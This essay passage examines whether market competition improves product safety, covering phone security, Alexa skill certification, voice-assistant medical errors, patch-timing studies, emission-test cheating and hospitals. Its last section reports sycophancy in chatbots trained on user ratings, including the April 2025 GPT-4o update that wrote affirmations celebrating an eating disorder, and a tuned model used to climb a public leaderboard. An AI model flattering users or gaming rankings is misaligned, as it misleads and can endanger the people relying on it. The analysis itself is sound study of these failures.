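In expensive phones, Apple and Google also compete on protections that few buyers could describe. Many serious attacks on phones use memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Memory tagging catches many of these errors. The processor attaches a small hidden number to each block of memory and to each reference to it, and stops the program if the numbers don't match.

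In 2023 Google's Pixel 8 became the first phone to offer memory tagging, but only as a setting for developers. In 2025 Google added it to an optional mode for people at high risk. That September Apple turned on its own version by default in the iPhone 17, for the core of the operating system and more than 70 other system programs. Apple said it had devoted a great deal of its chips' resources to the feature, and criticised Google's version as limited. Apple evidently wanted to beat Google at this, even though the feature was meant to stop spyware aimed at a small number of people.

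Exploit prices offer a rough check on whether such work makes phones harder to attack. In 2016 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $1.5 million for a complete attack on an iPhone and $200,000 for one on Android. In September 2019 it raised its top Android price to $2.5 million, above the $2 million it offered for the iPhone. Its founder said that sellers had flooded the market with iPhone attacks, while Google and Samsung had improved Android's security. In May 2020 Zerodium paused buying several kinds of iPhone attack because it had too many. If these figures are right, high-end Android phones had caught up with the iPhone in security, while many cheaper ones still received patches late or not at all.

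Advertised prices are weak evidence, though. They are the most a broker says it will pay, and they also serve as publicity. The conditions change too, so the 2016 and 2019 prices may not be quite comparable. An attack on Android may work on only a few models, so one that works on many is rare and expensive even if each phone is poorly protected. Prices also depend on demand. In 2023 a Russian broker, Operation Zero, offered up to $20 million for attacks on either system and said that its buyer was a country outside NATO.

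Attacks on individual parts of a phone also have a price. Klischies and colleagues cite offers from Zerodium of up to $200,000 for an attack on the modem, which connects a phone to the mobile network, and up to $100,000 for one on the Wi-Fi component. An attacker usually needs further flaws to reach the rest of the phone from these parts. But both run the chip makers' code, which neither Google nor the phone maker can easily fix.

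## Voice assistants: privacy, wrong answers and unprofitable growth

Amazon often made no profit when it sold its Echo speakers, which people use to talk to its assistant Alexa. According to an internal Amazon document quoted on Slashdot, the company wanted to earn money when people used its devices rather than when they bought them. Google sold a rival speaker, and for Christmas 2017 both firms cut the price of their smallest models to about $30.

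Amazon hoped that Echo owners would shop by voice, but they mostly set alarms and checked the weather. Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households* quotes a former senior employee: "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer." Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, though that figure also covers Kindles, Fire TV Sticks and video doorbells. Apple stayed out of the price war, selling its HomePod speaker for $349 in 2018. Most people got Siri with a phone that Apple sold at a profit.

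Amazon and Google also competed for outside developers, whose voice apps make an assistant more useful. Amazon, which calls these apps skills, announced that it had 10,000 in February 2017 and 100,000 in September 2019.

### 234 skills that broke the rules

Amazon reviews each Alexa skill before publishing it. In its developer guide, *Tips for Successful Alexa Skill Certification*, it promised that certified skills "are safe and work well". Cheng, Wilson and colleagues tested that promise between April 2019 and July 2020 for *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020). They submitted 234 simple skills for approval, each written to break one of 55 content or privacy rules. Some skills contained hate speech or advertisements, and others asked children for their names. The researchers removed the forbidden content once a skill had passed.

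Amazon approved 193 of the skills at the first attempt and rejected 41. The researchers reprogrammed the rejected skills to hold back the forbidden response until someone had opened the skill several times, and all 41 eventually passed. Google approved 148 of 381 similar apps (39%), even though the researchers tried the same trick on it. Among apps for children, Google approved 24% and Amazon 100%.

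Amazon's reviewers missed some obvious warning signs. The researchers submitted 20 skills within ten minutes from a single account, and Amazon approved all of them that day. When a children's skill asked for full names, Amazon's reviewers or their software provided them, then approved the skill.

These results show what a dishonest developer could have got past the reviewers, but not how many developers did. Cheng and colleagues also tested 755 of the 3,401 children's skills in Amazon's store and found that 31 (4%) broke the rules. They had picked skills that seemed likely to cause trouble, because they had low ratings or a privacy policy that suggested they collected data. The rate among all the children's skills in Amazon's store was therefore probably between 1%, if none of the untested skills broke the rules, and 4%. In Google's store, the researchers tested all 114 children's apps and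 found one (1%) that broke the rules.

Larger audits found other problems. SkillExplorer, an automated tool, tested about 31,000 apps from the two stores and found over 1,000 that asked for personal information in ways that broke the developer rules. *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, published in 2021 by Christopher Lentzsch, Martin Degeling and colleagues, examined 90,194 Alexa skills from seven countries. One of the researchers' main concerns, according to Help Net Security's *Alexa Skills*, was that since 2017 Amazon had switched some skills on automatically when a user asked a matching question, so people could no longer easily tell who was answering. My TechDecisions' *Amazon Alexa Users Should Vet Their Downloaded Skills* reports that 9,948 skills in the American store shared their opening phrase with another skill.

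### Rivalry or lack of revenue

Lack of revenue is a poor explanation for Amazon's weak checks in 2019. The company was choosing to lose billions of dollars on its devices and had thousands of people working on Alexa, so it could have afforded more reviewers. Google also earned little from its assistant, yet it rejected most of the forbidden apps. Rivalry alone doesn't explain the difference either, since each firm was the other's main competitor in smart speakers.

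The firms differed in how much they wanted a large number of apps. Amazon let each developer publish unlimited skills and allowed several skills to share a name. Google limited each account to 12 apps and required every name to sound different. Competition to offer more apps probably explains more of Amazon's leniency than the company's financial losses do, although nobody outside Amazon knows what it spent on reviewing skills.

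The design of both stores also made them hard to police. A skill runs on its developer's own server, so reviewers never see the code, and the developer can change it after approval without another review. This arrangement suits developers, as the lax security of early Windows did, because they can keep their code secret and update it often.

Money became a bigger constraint later. Alexa had a hiring freeze by late 2019, and Amazon laid off devices staff in November 2022. Fortune (2022) pointed out that improving Alexa would take more money and people just when the chief executive was cutting costs. Competition had partly caused the shortage, because selling speakers at cost had put them in millions of homes but left no profit to pay for supporting them.

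The researchers' publicity had some effect. Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added checks, and Google removed the offending children's app and paid them a bounty. Google stopped supporting outside voice apps of this kind in June 2023.

### Medical questions

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when people rely on assistants for medical advice. They gave 54 volunteers written problems about medicines and emergencies. The volunteers questioned Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant in their own words, for up to five minutes per problem, and then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist judged the worst harm each action could cause.

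In one problem, the volunteer was taking the opioid painkiller OxyContin and wanted to know how many drinks were safe on a night out. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The volunteer took this to mean that drinking was fine until then, a conclusion the judges rated as potentially fatal.

The volunteers settled on an action in 168 of 394 attempts. Of those actions, 49 (29%) could have caused harm and 27 (16%) could have caused death.

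| | Alexa | Siri | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 136 | 129 | 129 |
| Volunteer chose an action | 11 | 100 | 57 |
| Action could have caused harm | 2 | 27 | 20 |
| Harmful share of actions | 18% | 27% | 35% |
| Median satisfaction (1 to 7) | 1 | 6 | 4 |

Alexa did the least harm because it hardly ever gave a usable answer. Siri was involved in the most potentially harmful actions, mainly because it produced the most answers, but a larger share of the actions involving Google Assistant were potentially harmful. The volunteers liked Siri best and said they were most likely to follow its advice, partly because it showed them web pages to choose from. Their preference supports the third premise, that users cannot see how safe a product is. A firm that wanted satisfied users had a strong incentive to make its assistant answer more questions, whether or not the answers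 were safe.

The percentages overstate how dangerous the assistants were in ordinary use. Bickmore and colleagues deliberately wrote problems too hard for the assistants, and the judges assumed the worst case. The assistant alone was to blame in only 13 of the 44 harmful cases the researchers analysed in detail. Siri also ran on a tablet with a screen, while the other two only spoke, so some of the difference comes from the devices.

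### More right answers

On easier questions, the assistants improved quickly while the firms were competing. Loup Ventures, a venture capital firm, asked each assistant the same 800 questions every year, covering shopping, directions, general knowledge, local information and simple commands. ETCentric's *Google Assistant Wins Top Spot in Loup Ventures IQ Test* (2019) reports that Google Assistant rose from 85.5% correct in 2018 to 92.9% in 2019, Siri from 78.5% to 83.1%, and Alexa from 61.4% to 79.8%. Google and Amazon each roughly halved their share of wrong answers, while Apple cut its share by about a fifth.

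This fits the argument for competition, since anyone can tell when an assistant gets the weather wrong, and the two firms competing hardest for the home market improved the most. But speech recognition was improving everywhere in those years, and there is no comparable assistant without a rival to measure them against. Cult of Mac's *IQ test of virtual assistants shows Siri's smarts are on the rise* reports an apparent jump for Siri from 66% in 2017, but this is even weaker evidence because, as VentureBeat noted, Loup Ventures changed its questions that year. The tests also measured reliability on questions where a wrong answer rarely hurts anyone. If an assistant gets these right, people may become more willing to trust it with harder ones.

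### The people who listened

Some of the improvement depended on people listening to recordings of customers. When an assistant mishears a request, a person can write down the right words, and engineers can use the correction to train the software. Few customers knew about this until 2019.

In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to Alexa recordings. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor, including 153 in which nobody had clearly said the phrase meant to activate it. Later that month a contractor told the *Guardian* that Apple's reviewers regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex.

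Google paused human review of recordings in July. Apple suspended its own reviews at the start of August and apologised at the end of the month. On 2 August Amazon added a setting that let customers refuse such review. By the end of the year Apple and Google reviewed recordings only from people who had opted in, while Amazon's customers still had to opt out.

Publicity explains most of this. All three firms had listened to recordings for years while competing with each other, and even Apple, which advertised its privacy on a billboard in Las Vegas that January, had not tried to win customers by stopping. Rivalry may have hurried Amazon, which waited almost four months after Bloomberg's report and then acted within a day or so of Apple's suspension. But Amazon may instead have been worried about regulators, because a German one had just announced proceedings against Google. Rivalry did not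 make Amazon match the stricter opt-in rule.

The legal penalties came years later and were small. In May 2023 the US government accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and of failing to delete data properly when parents asked. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law on children's privacy, said the recordings were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand children, who speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but paid $25 million, about a thousandth of what its devices business lost from 2017 to 2021.

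Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over accidental Siri recordings, and the court gave final approval in October 2025, according to Lowey's *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*. Customers could claim up to $20 per device. Apple also agreed to delete recordings from before October 2019, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* (2025), but admitted no wrongdoing. At its 2025 rate of profit, Apple earned $95 million in less than eight hours. In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case, also without admitting fault. Settlements of this size would hardly change either firm's plans, even if it had foreseen them.

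### Alexa+

In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a new version of Alexa built on a large language model, as it tried to catch up with general chatbots. On 28 March it withdrew a privacy option that had let US owners of three Echo models have their speech turned into text on the device, so that no recording left the house. Amazon said it did this because its new AI features needed the processing power of its data centres.

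This looks like crowding out, since Amazon gave up a protection to add features that its rivals already had. But the loss was small. Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of its customers used the option, and customers could still tell Amazon not to keep recordings after processing them. With so few users, Amazon also risked almost nothing by removing the option.

Amazon released Alexa+ gradually, beginning with a limited "early access" version in the US. It opened the service to all Canadians in June 2026 (Quintet, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians*, 2026) and started early access in Japan on 29 October. A gradual release limits how many people a fault can reach, but it also uses the first customers as testers. Some faults remained, and in October 2026 Amazon confirmed that Alexa+ could get stuck repeating the word "la" (WinFuture, *Lalala*, 2026).

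The new version also gives Amazon a way to make money from Alexa. In Japan, Alexa+ will cost 3,000 yen a month after early access but nothing extra for members of Prime, Amazon's subscription service, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026). Amazon uses the same arrangement in the US. If Alexa+ persuades people to keep paying for Prime, Amazon will lose money when they cancel because the assistant is bad, which was hardly true of the earlier Alexa.

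### Apple's late Siri

In June 2024, Apple showed a version of Siri that could search a user's personal data, understand what was on the screen and operate apps. The demonstration was a video mock-up of a barely working prototype, according to *Apple's Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Malaysia. Apple then advertised these features to sell the iPhone 16, but postponed them indefinitely in March 2025.

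Robby Walker, who ran the Siri team, told his staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. He added that "our competitors might have launched them in this state or worse". Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) that more work on the first design would not have made it good enough, so Apple had moved to a second one.

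The replacement was also late. Apple reportedly planned to release the features in early 2026 and missed that date, according to Wccftech's *Apple Pays Quarter Of A Billion Dollars For Overpromising And Underdelivering*. It released the new assistant, Siri AI, on 14 September 2026, 27 months after the original demonstration. Google's Gemini models helped to train it. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) found in early tests that the assistant could answer complex questions. Apple left it out of the iPhone and iPad releases in the European Union, and blamed the Digital Markets Act.

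The most easily measured cost is Apple's $250 million settlement with customers who said it had sold them phones with features that did not exist. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) puts the alleged damages at about $2.26 billion for 37 million devices, or roughly $61 each. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), each claimant would normally get $25 per device and at most $95. The final hearing is in September 2027.

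Apple's customers could sue over the delay only because it had advertised the features before they worked. The case may make delay less attractive to other firms, because a company that has already advertised a feature can reduce its legal risk by releasing a poor version on time. Apple's shares fell 16% between the start of 2025 and mid-March, but most technology shares were also falling then.

The delay did not drive many customers away. In the last quarter of 2025, when the new Siri had still not been released, Apple's iPhone revenue reached a record and was about 23% higher than a year earlier. People rarely choose a phone for its assistant, and switching phones is inconvenient. Apple had little to gain by being first, and under the crowding-out argument, a firm in that position is expected to wait.

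So the delay shows that competition doesn't always make firms release unfinished products, but it doesn't disprove the narrower argument about races for users who will later find it hard to leave. The delay also concerned faults that every user would have noticed, and Apple was less careful with a feature whose mistakes were harder to spot. In late 2024 its software began summarising news alerts with AI, and BBC readers received a summary with the false claim that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended the news summaries in January 2025, about a month after the BBC complained.

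## What statistical studies find about rivals and quality

Competition in browsers, phones and voice assistants often changed at the same time as attacks, publicity, laws, profits and the demands of business customers. For example, no one can observe how much companies would have invested in safety in the 2000s if the worms had spread but Firefox had not existed. Case histories can therefore suggest that rivalry mattered, but not how much it raised or lowered safety investment.

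Researchers can get better evidence from many cases in which the number of rivals varies and little else does. Two teams have looked for such cases in records of how long vendors take to patch flaws. One found that rivals make vendors patch faster, and the other found that more rivals make them patch more slowly.

### Vendors that share a flaw

Programs from different vendors often contain the same code, so several vendors may need to patch the same flaw. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) uses such flaws to separate two kinds of pressure to release patches. The competition effect arises when vendors of similar products share a flaw, because customers can compare their responses and punish the slower vendor. The disclosure threat arises because the first vendor to release a patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then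 use it against the other vendors' customers. This threat exists even if the vendors sell quite different products.

On average, vendors released patches 52 days earlier because of competition and 24 days earlier because of the threat of disclosure. They also patched a product about 2.5 days faster for every 10% more of it they sold.

When two programs share a flaw, an attacker can study the first program's patch to work out how to attack the other before it is patched too. *The Attack of the Clones* examined 80 flaws in code shared by two popular Windows programs. The two patches typically came 11 days apart, and in the worst case 118 days apart.

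*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), the published version of the competition study, still reports that vendors patch faster when a direct rival has the same flaw, and also when a firm in a different market has it. The abstract no longer gives either effect in days, so the figures of 52 and 24 days are best treated as early estimates.

The main advantage of this design is that all the vendors have the same flaw to fix. But flaws in widely shared code may also get more attention, and once one firm has written a fix, others may be able to copy it. Either effect would make patches arrive sooner when more vendors are affected, even without competition. These effects probably aren't the whole explanation, though, because in the 2005 estimates it mattered a lot whether the other vendors were rivals.

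### More browsers, slower patches

In Jo's model of free products, extra rivals weaken each firm's reason to invest. She tested the model on 586 browser flaws from 2007 to 2016, using data from three programs that find or buy information about flaws and pass it to vendors: the Zero Day Initiative, iDefense and Google's Project Zero. These programs are among the few public sources for when a vendor learned of a flaw. Vendors took an average of 100 days to patch a flaw, and the longest took 302 days.

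For each flaw, Jo counted the browsers that had more than 0.5% of the market at the time, and found between four and eight. She then used a regression to estimate how each factor affected patch time with the others held constant.

| Difference between two flaws | Patch arrives earlier by about |
|---|---|
| One browser fewer in the market | 5 days |
| One point more on a ten-point scale of severity | 5 days |
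| Reported one year later | 6 days |
| In Firefox instead of Internet Explorer | 24 days |
| Disclosed early | 49 days |

The effect of a rival is small and uncertain. Jo's standard error implies a range of roughly 1 to 10 days, and the gap between Firefox and Internet Explorer is more than four times the central estimate. Mozilla and Microsoft faced the same number of browsers in the market, so that number can't explain why Mozilla was faster.

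That number was also the same for every flaw reported in a given quarter, so the estimate comes from comparing at most 40 quarters, not 586 independent cases. Jo allows for a steady trend over time, but any other change at a vendor that coincided with a change in the number of browsers could distort the result.

Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the 586 flaws (75%) in Jo's sample, though it had only 29% of the browser flaws in the US government's vulnerability database. Chrome had slightly more flaws than Internet Explorer in that database but contributed only 32 to the sample. So her main finding is largely that Microsoft patched Internet Explorer faster in quarters when fewer browsers had more than 0.5% of the market. A browser slipping from 0.6% to 0.4% of users would lower that count, but it seems unlikely to make Microsoft patch faster.

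This objection applies less to Jo's second measure of competition, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index adds up the squares of all firms' market shares, so small browsers hardly affect it. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 1 for a monopoly. In Jo's data it ranged from 0.25 to 0.58, and her estimate implies that patches came about 28 days earlier when the market was most concentrated than when it was least concentrated.

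She also looked separately at dominant vendors. For an ordinary vendor, one fewer rival meant a patch 5.4 days earlier. For a vendor with at least 40% of the market, her coefficients add up to a patch 3.6 days later, which fits the idea that dominant firms slacken when rivals disappear. But these figures come from an ordinary least-squares regression, and her estimates of the effects of dominance are statistically significant only in a negative binomial regression, a method for analysing counts. Taken literally, the least-squares estimates also imply that dominant vendors are slower than others only when the market has fewer than five browsers, and the average was almost seven.

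The published version, Jo's *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018 and confirms that vendors patch faster in a more concentrated market, but less so if they are too dominant. Its data start two years later than the earlier version's, leaving out the years when Internet Explorer was strongest, and end two years later, adding years in which Chrome led, so the pattern doesn't depend on those early years.

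### How both teams can be right

Arora and his co-authors looked at whether a vendor shared a particular flaw with a rival, while Jo counted the browsers in the market. When two vendors share a flaw, customers can see both respond to the same problem at the same time, which is about as visible as security gets. Adding another browser to the market doesn't make the security of the existing ones any easier to judge.

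The studies also compared different levels of competition. Jo's data always included at least four browsers, so it can't show the gain that her model predicts when a monopolist gets its first rival. Comparing firms that have a rival with the same flaw to firms that have none is closer to the step from one firm to two.

The teams broadly agree about the effect of firm size. Arora and colleagues found that vendors with larger sales patch faster. When there are fewer browsers, each has more users on average and can spread the cost of a patch over them.

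The studies also cover different periods. According to Jo, the earlier one covers many kinds of software between 2000 and 2003, while all the flaws in hers came from programs that set disclosure deadlines. A deadline already gives a vendor a reason to fix a flaw quickly, so a rival may have less effect.

Neither team measured how many flaws the products had at release. Rivalry may also have led vendors to release products earlier and with more bugs, as Arora and colleagues predicted in *Sell First, Fix Later*. The 52 days could therefore be a sign of crowding out before release, or at least of a shift in spending from testing to repair.

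A patch also has to reach users. *The Attack of the Clones* found that typically no more than 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch when attack code for a flaw appeared. In *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2024) studied 18 years of updates at medium and large American organisations and found that some did not update even when a fix for a severe flaw was available. The cost of updating mattered, including whether the software ran in the cloud and whether the update was a small change or a major overhaul.

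### Do deadlines work better than rivals?

In Jo's estimates, early disclosure makes about ten times as much difference to patching time as one rival does. But much of this may be because quick patches cause early disclosure, since the programs usually publish a flaw once the vendor has patched it.

Suppose that patch times are spread evenly between 0 and 200 days, that every flaw becomes public on the day of its patch, and that "early" means within 90 days. Flaws disclosed early will have an average patch time of 45 days and the rest will average 145 days, a gap of 100 days, even though disclosure had no effect on patch times.

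Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang avoided this problem in a 2010 study by following each flaw over time and recording whether it became public before the patch. On any given day, a vendor with an unpatched flaw was almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was already public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

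There is a complication in the raw data. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted it and found that public flaws actually went unpatched for longer than those known only to the vendor. The blog suggests that people who find the most dangerous flaws tend to report them privately, and vendors fix those first. A comparison that ignores severity would then make disclosure look harmful. (The blog's own regression doesn't settle the matter, because its author seems to have read a higher rate of patching as a longer wait.)

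Deadlines have since become normal. The CERT Coordination Center publishes flaws after 45 days. When Jo wrote her paper, the Zero Day Initiative gave vendors four months, iDefense six months and Project Zero 90 days. In 2021 Project Zero began waiting another 30 days before publishing the details if the vendor met the 90-day deadline, so that users had time to install the patch. Its deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing which product a flaw was in within a week of reporting it, but not how the flaw worked.

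Vendors mostly meet these deadlines. Project Zero reported in 2022 that vendors had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws it sent them with a 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average time to fix a flaw was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Among browsers, Chrome took an average of 30 days, Firefox 38 and Apple's WebKit 73. Apple took 12 days to write a WebKit fix and another 61 to release it. WebKit was the only one of the three engines that had no competition on the iPhone, but a comparison of three browsers and 75 flaws can't show that this was why its fixes took longer.

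Disclosure deadlines depend partly on competition, because Google pays for Project Zero and many of the flaws it reports are in rivals' products. In February 2017, Project Zero published a flaw in Internet Explorer and Edge when its 90-day deadline ran out, and Microsoft didn't release a patch until March. A company with no competitors would have less reason to employ people to find faults in other firms' software. But the Zero Day Initiative and CERT also set deadlines, though neither sells a browser, and a monopolist would face those too.

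Publishing a flaw is also different from publishing a working attack. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on an analysis of 473 flaws with public exploits. When exploit code came out before the patch, criminals got a head start, and companies showed no greater urgency to fix the problem. Publicity may lead a vendor to release a patch sooner without leading its customers to install it sooner.

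### What investors expect

If customers punish insecure vendors, a vendor's shares should fall when a flaw in its product becomes public. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal tested this in 2007 using about 150 announcements. The vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average. It fell further if the flaw was severe or if the vendor had no patch ready, was small, or had strong competition.

The result for competition supports the view that security flaws cost companies more when they have rivals. A 0.6% loss is $300 million for a company worth $50 billion, three times what Microsoft said it spent on its security review in 2002. However, the study covers only flaws important enough to reach newspapers or official warnings. Most flaws never do, and investors presumably ignore them. Share prices also reflect what investors expected, which may differ from what customers did.

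### Cheating on emission tests

In other industries, researchers have measured quality more directly and on a larger scale. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle-emission tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 garages and other test sites in New York State. The state fixed the price, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price, but they could compete by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a loyal customer could be worth thousands of dollars in repairs.

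About 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival test site within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage. Because only 7% of cars failed, that increase amounts to passing slightly more than one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

Bennett and colleagues checked in several ways whether competition made garages more lenient. Organisations that tested their own vehicles, such as police departments and utilities, had no customers to lose, and their test sites did not become more lenient when others were nearby. Owners of luxury cars rarely switched garages, and competition had little effect on their cars' pass rates. New garages, which had the most customers to win, were the most lenient when they had competition.

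The researchers also identified one method of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults just before the test, but several of its monitoring systems then won't have run long enough to give a result. The rules allow two missing results for cars from before 2001 and one for newer cars. Competition raised pass rates more for the older cars, on which this method works better.

But nearby rivals explain only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies cited by Bennett and colleagues estimate that testers fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of failing cars. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Garages without a close rival evidently cheat as well. They still face competition because drivers can travel further, so the total effect of competition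 may be larger than the effect of one more nearby garage.

### Competing to keep patients alive

English hospitals also competed at fixed prices, with the opposite result. From 2006 the National Health Service let patients choose where to have planned treatment, and the government set the price of each procedure. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared hospitals with many others nearby to hospitals with few, before and after the change. They reported in 2013 that deaths fell more where patients had more choice, and that costs did not rise. A 10% fall in market concentration reduced deaths within 30 days of a heart attack by about 3%. Zack Cooper and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2011.

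Critics objected that people having heart attacks don't choose a hospital, because an ambulance takes them to the nearest suitable one. The researchers answered that heart-attack deaths are a good measure of a hospital's overall quality, and that managers who have to attract patients for planned operations improve the whole hospital.

Nicholas Bloom, Propper and two colleagues found support for this in a 2015 study of British hospitals. Governments avoid closing hospitals in constituencies where the vote is close, so some areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to the quality of care. Hospitals with more rivals for this political reason were better managed, and fewer of their heart-attack patients died. This study comes closer to isolating the effect of competition than any of the software studies.

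Competition between English hospitals had not always saved lives. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts with local health authorities and family doctors, who could negotiate over price and had little information about death rates. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in 2008 that heart-attack deaths in those years were higher where hospitals faced more competition, while waiting times were shorter. Buyers could see waiting times, so hospitals seem to have focused on shortening them.

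### Whether the customer wants it

Competition improved the hospitals but corrupted emissions testing at the garages because their customers wanted different things. Fixed prices can't explain the difference, since both markets had them. Patients want to survive, while drivers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe most of the pollution. Rivalry gave customers more of what they wanted in both markets, but only in the hospitals was this also what the researchers measured as quality. For competition to improve quality, whoever chooses the supplier must also be able to see that quality, as the hospitals of the 1990s show.

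Software safety includes all three situations. Phone buyers want a battery that doesn't catch fire and will notice if it does, so battery safety resembles survival in the later hospital studies. They also want a secure modem but can't tell whether they have one, which is closer to the situation with hospitals in the 1990s. Preventing a home computer from being used to attack strangers is more like the emission test, since the owner gains little and may resent the inconvenience. Amazon's review of Alexa skills is also like the emission test if the customers are the developers, who want approval.

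Customers want patches, and patches are fairly easy to see when two vendors have the same flaw. The evidence that rivals speed up patches is strongest in that case. This evidence can't be extended to protections that customers would rather do without. The emission tests, where extra rivals did harm, are a better guide to those protections.

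## AI products tuned to what users approve of

A chatbot's maker can train the model on its users' approval. If people give better ratings to answers that flatter them, the model learns to flatter. The maker can please its users this way without anyone deciding to do anything wrong, whereas a garage that passes a faulty car to please the driver has to break a rule.

Older platforms were only weakly tuned to what users approved of. Browser makers knew that people liked speed, but engineers still had to decide to build a faster compiler. Amazon trained Alexa on recordings of its customers, but mainly to recognize their speech, which has little to do with whether they liked the answers. Chatbot companies compete for users' approval, and that approval can directly shape the chatbot's answers.

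### From a thumbs-up to a different answer

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, OpenAI's system scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several measures, called reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer can supply one of these signals.

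Such ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that people comparing two answers tended to favour the one that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

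In a hypothetical example, a user asks an AI model about a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 by the company's own standards and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total, the candid answer gets 8 − 3*w* and the flattering one gets 6 + 3*w*, so the candid answer scores higher when *w* is below a third. A change that gives ratings a weight of 20% keeps the candid answer ahead. Two such changes may each look fine when engineers test them separately, but together they bring the weight to 40%, and the model learns to flatter.

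Return visits can also shape a chatbot through A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with that of people using the old one. If the company keeps only the versions that bring people back more often, its chatbot will get better at bringing people back, whatever their reason for returning.

Companies also compete for approval in public. The website LMArena shows visitors two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer, and ranks models by the votes. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked second, but Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which wrote long answers full of emojis. The public version later ranked 32nd. The gap suggests that a company can win many votes by changing a model's style, though nobody showed that the tuned version was less safe.

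### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April. The update changed how the model used feedback from users, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one case, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

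OpenAI had checked the update in several ways.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so a model that harmed a well-meaning user by agreeing with her could pass them. The experts had not named sycophancy as the problem either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of their doubts, but released it because users in the A/B test had liked it. The company later described this decision as "the wrong call". That November, the *New York Times* reported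 that people who tried the new version had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the faulty update for around four days. The repair was far quicker than Microsoft's patch for Internet Explorer in 2004, and users didn't have to install anything, but it couldn't undo decisions they had already made on ChatGPT's advice.

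Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a rival or a deadline. A company with no competitors might have made the same mistake, because user ratings are easy to collect and usually informative. Competition gives a company more reason to care whether users come back, but nothing in the accounts shows that it was the deciding factor here.

Ignorance is a poor excuse, though, because OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

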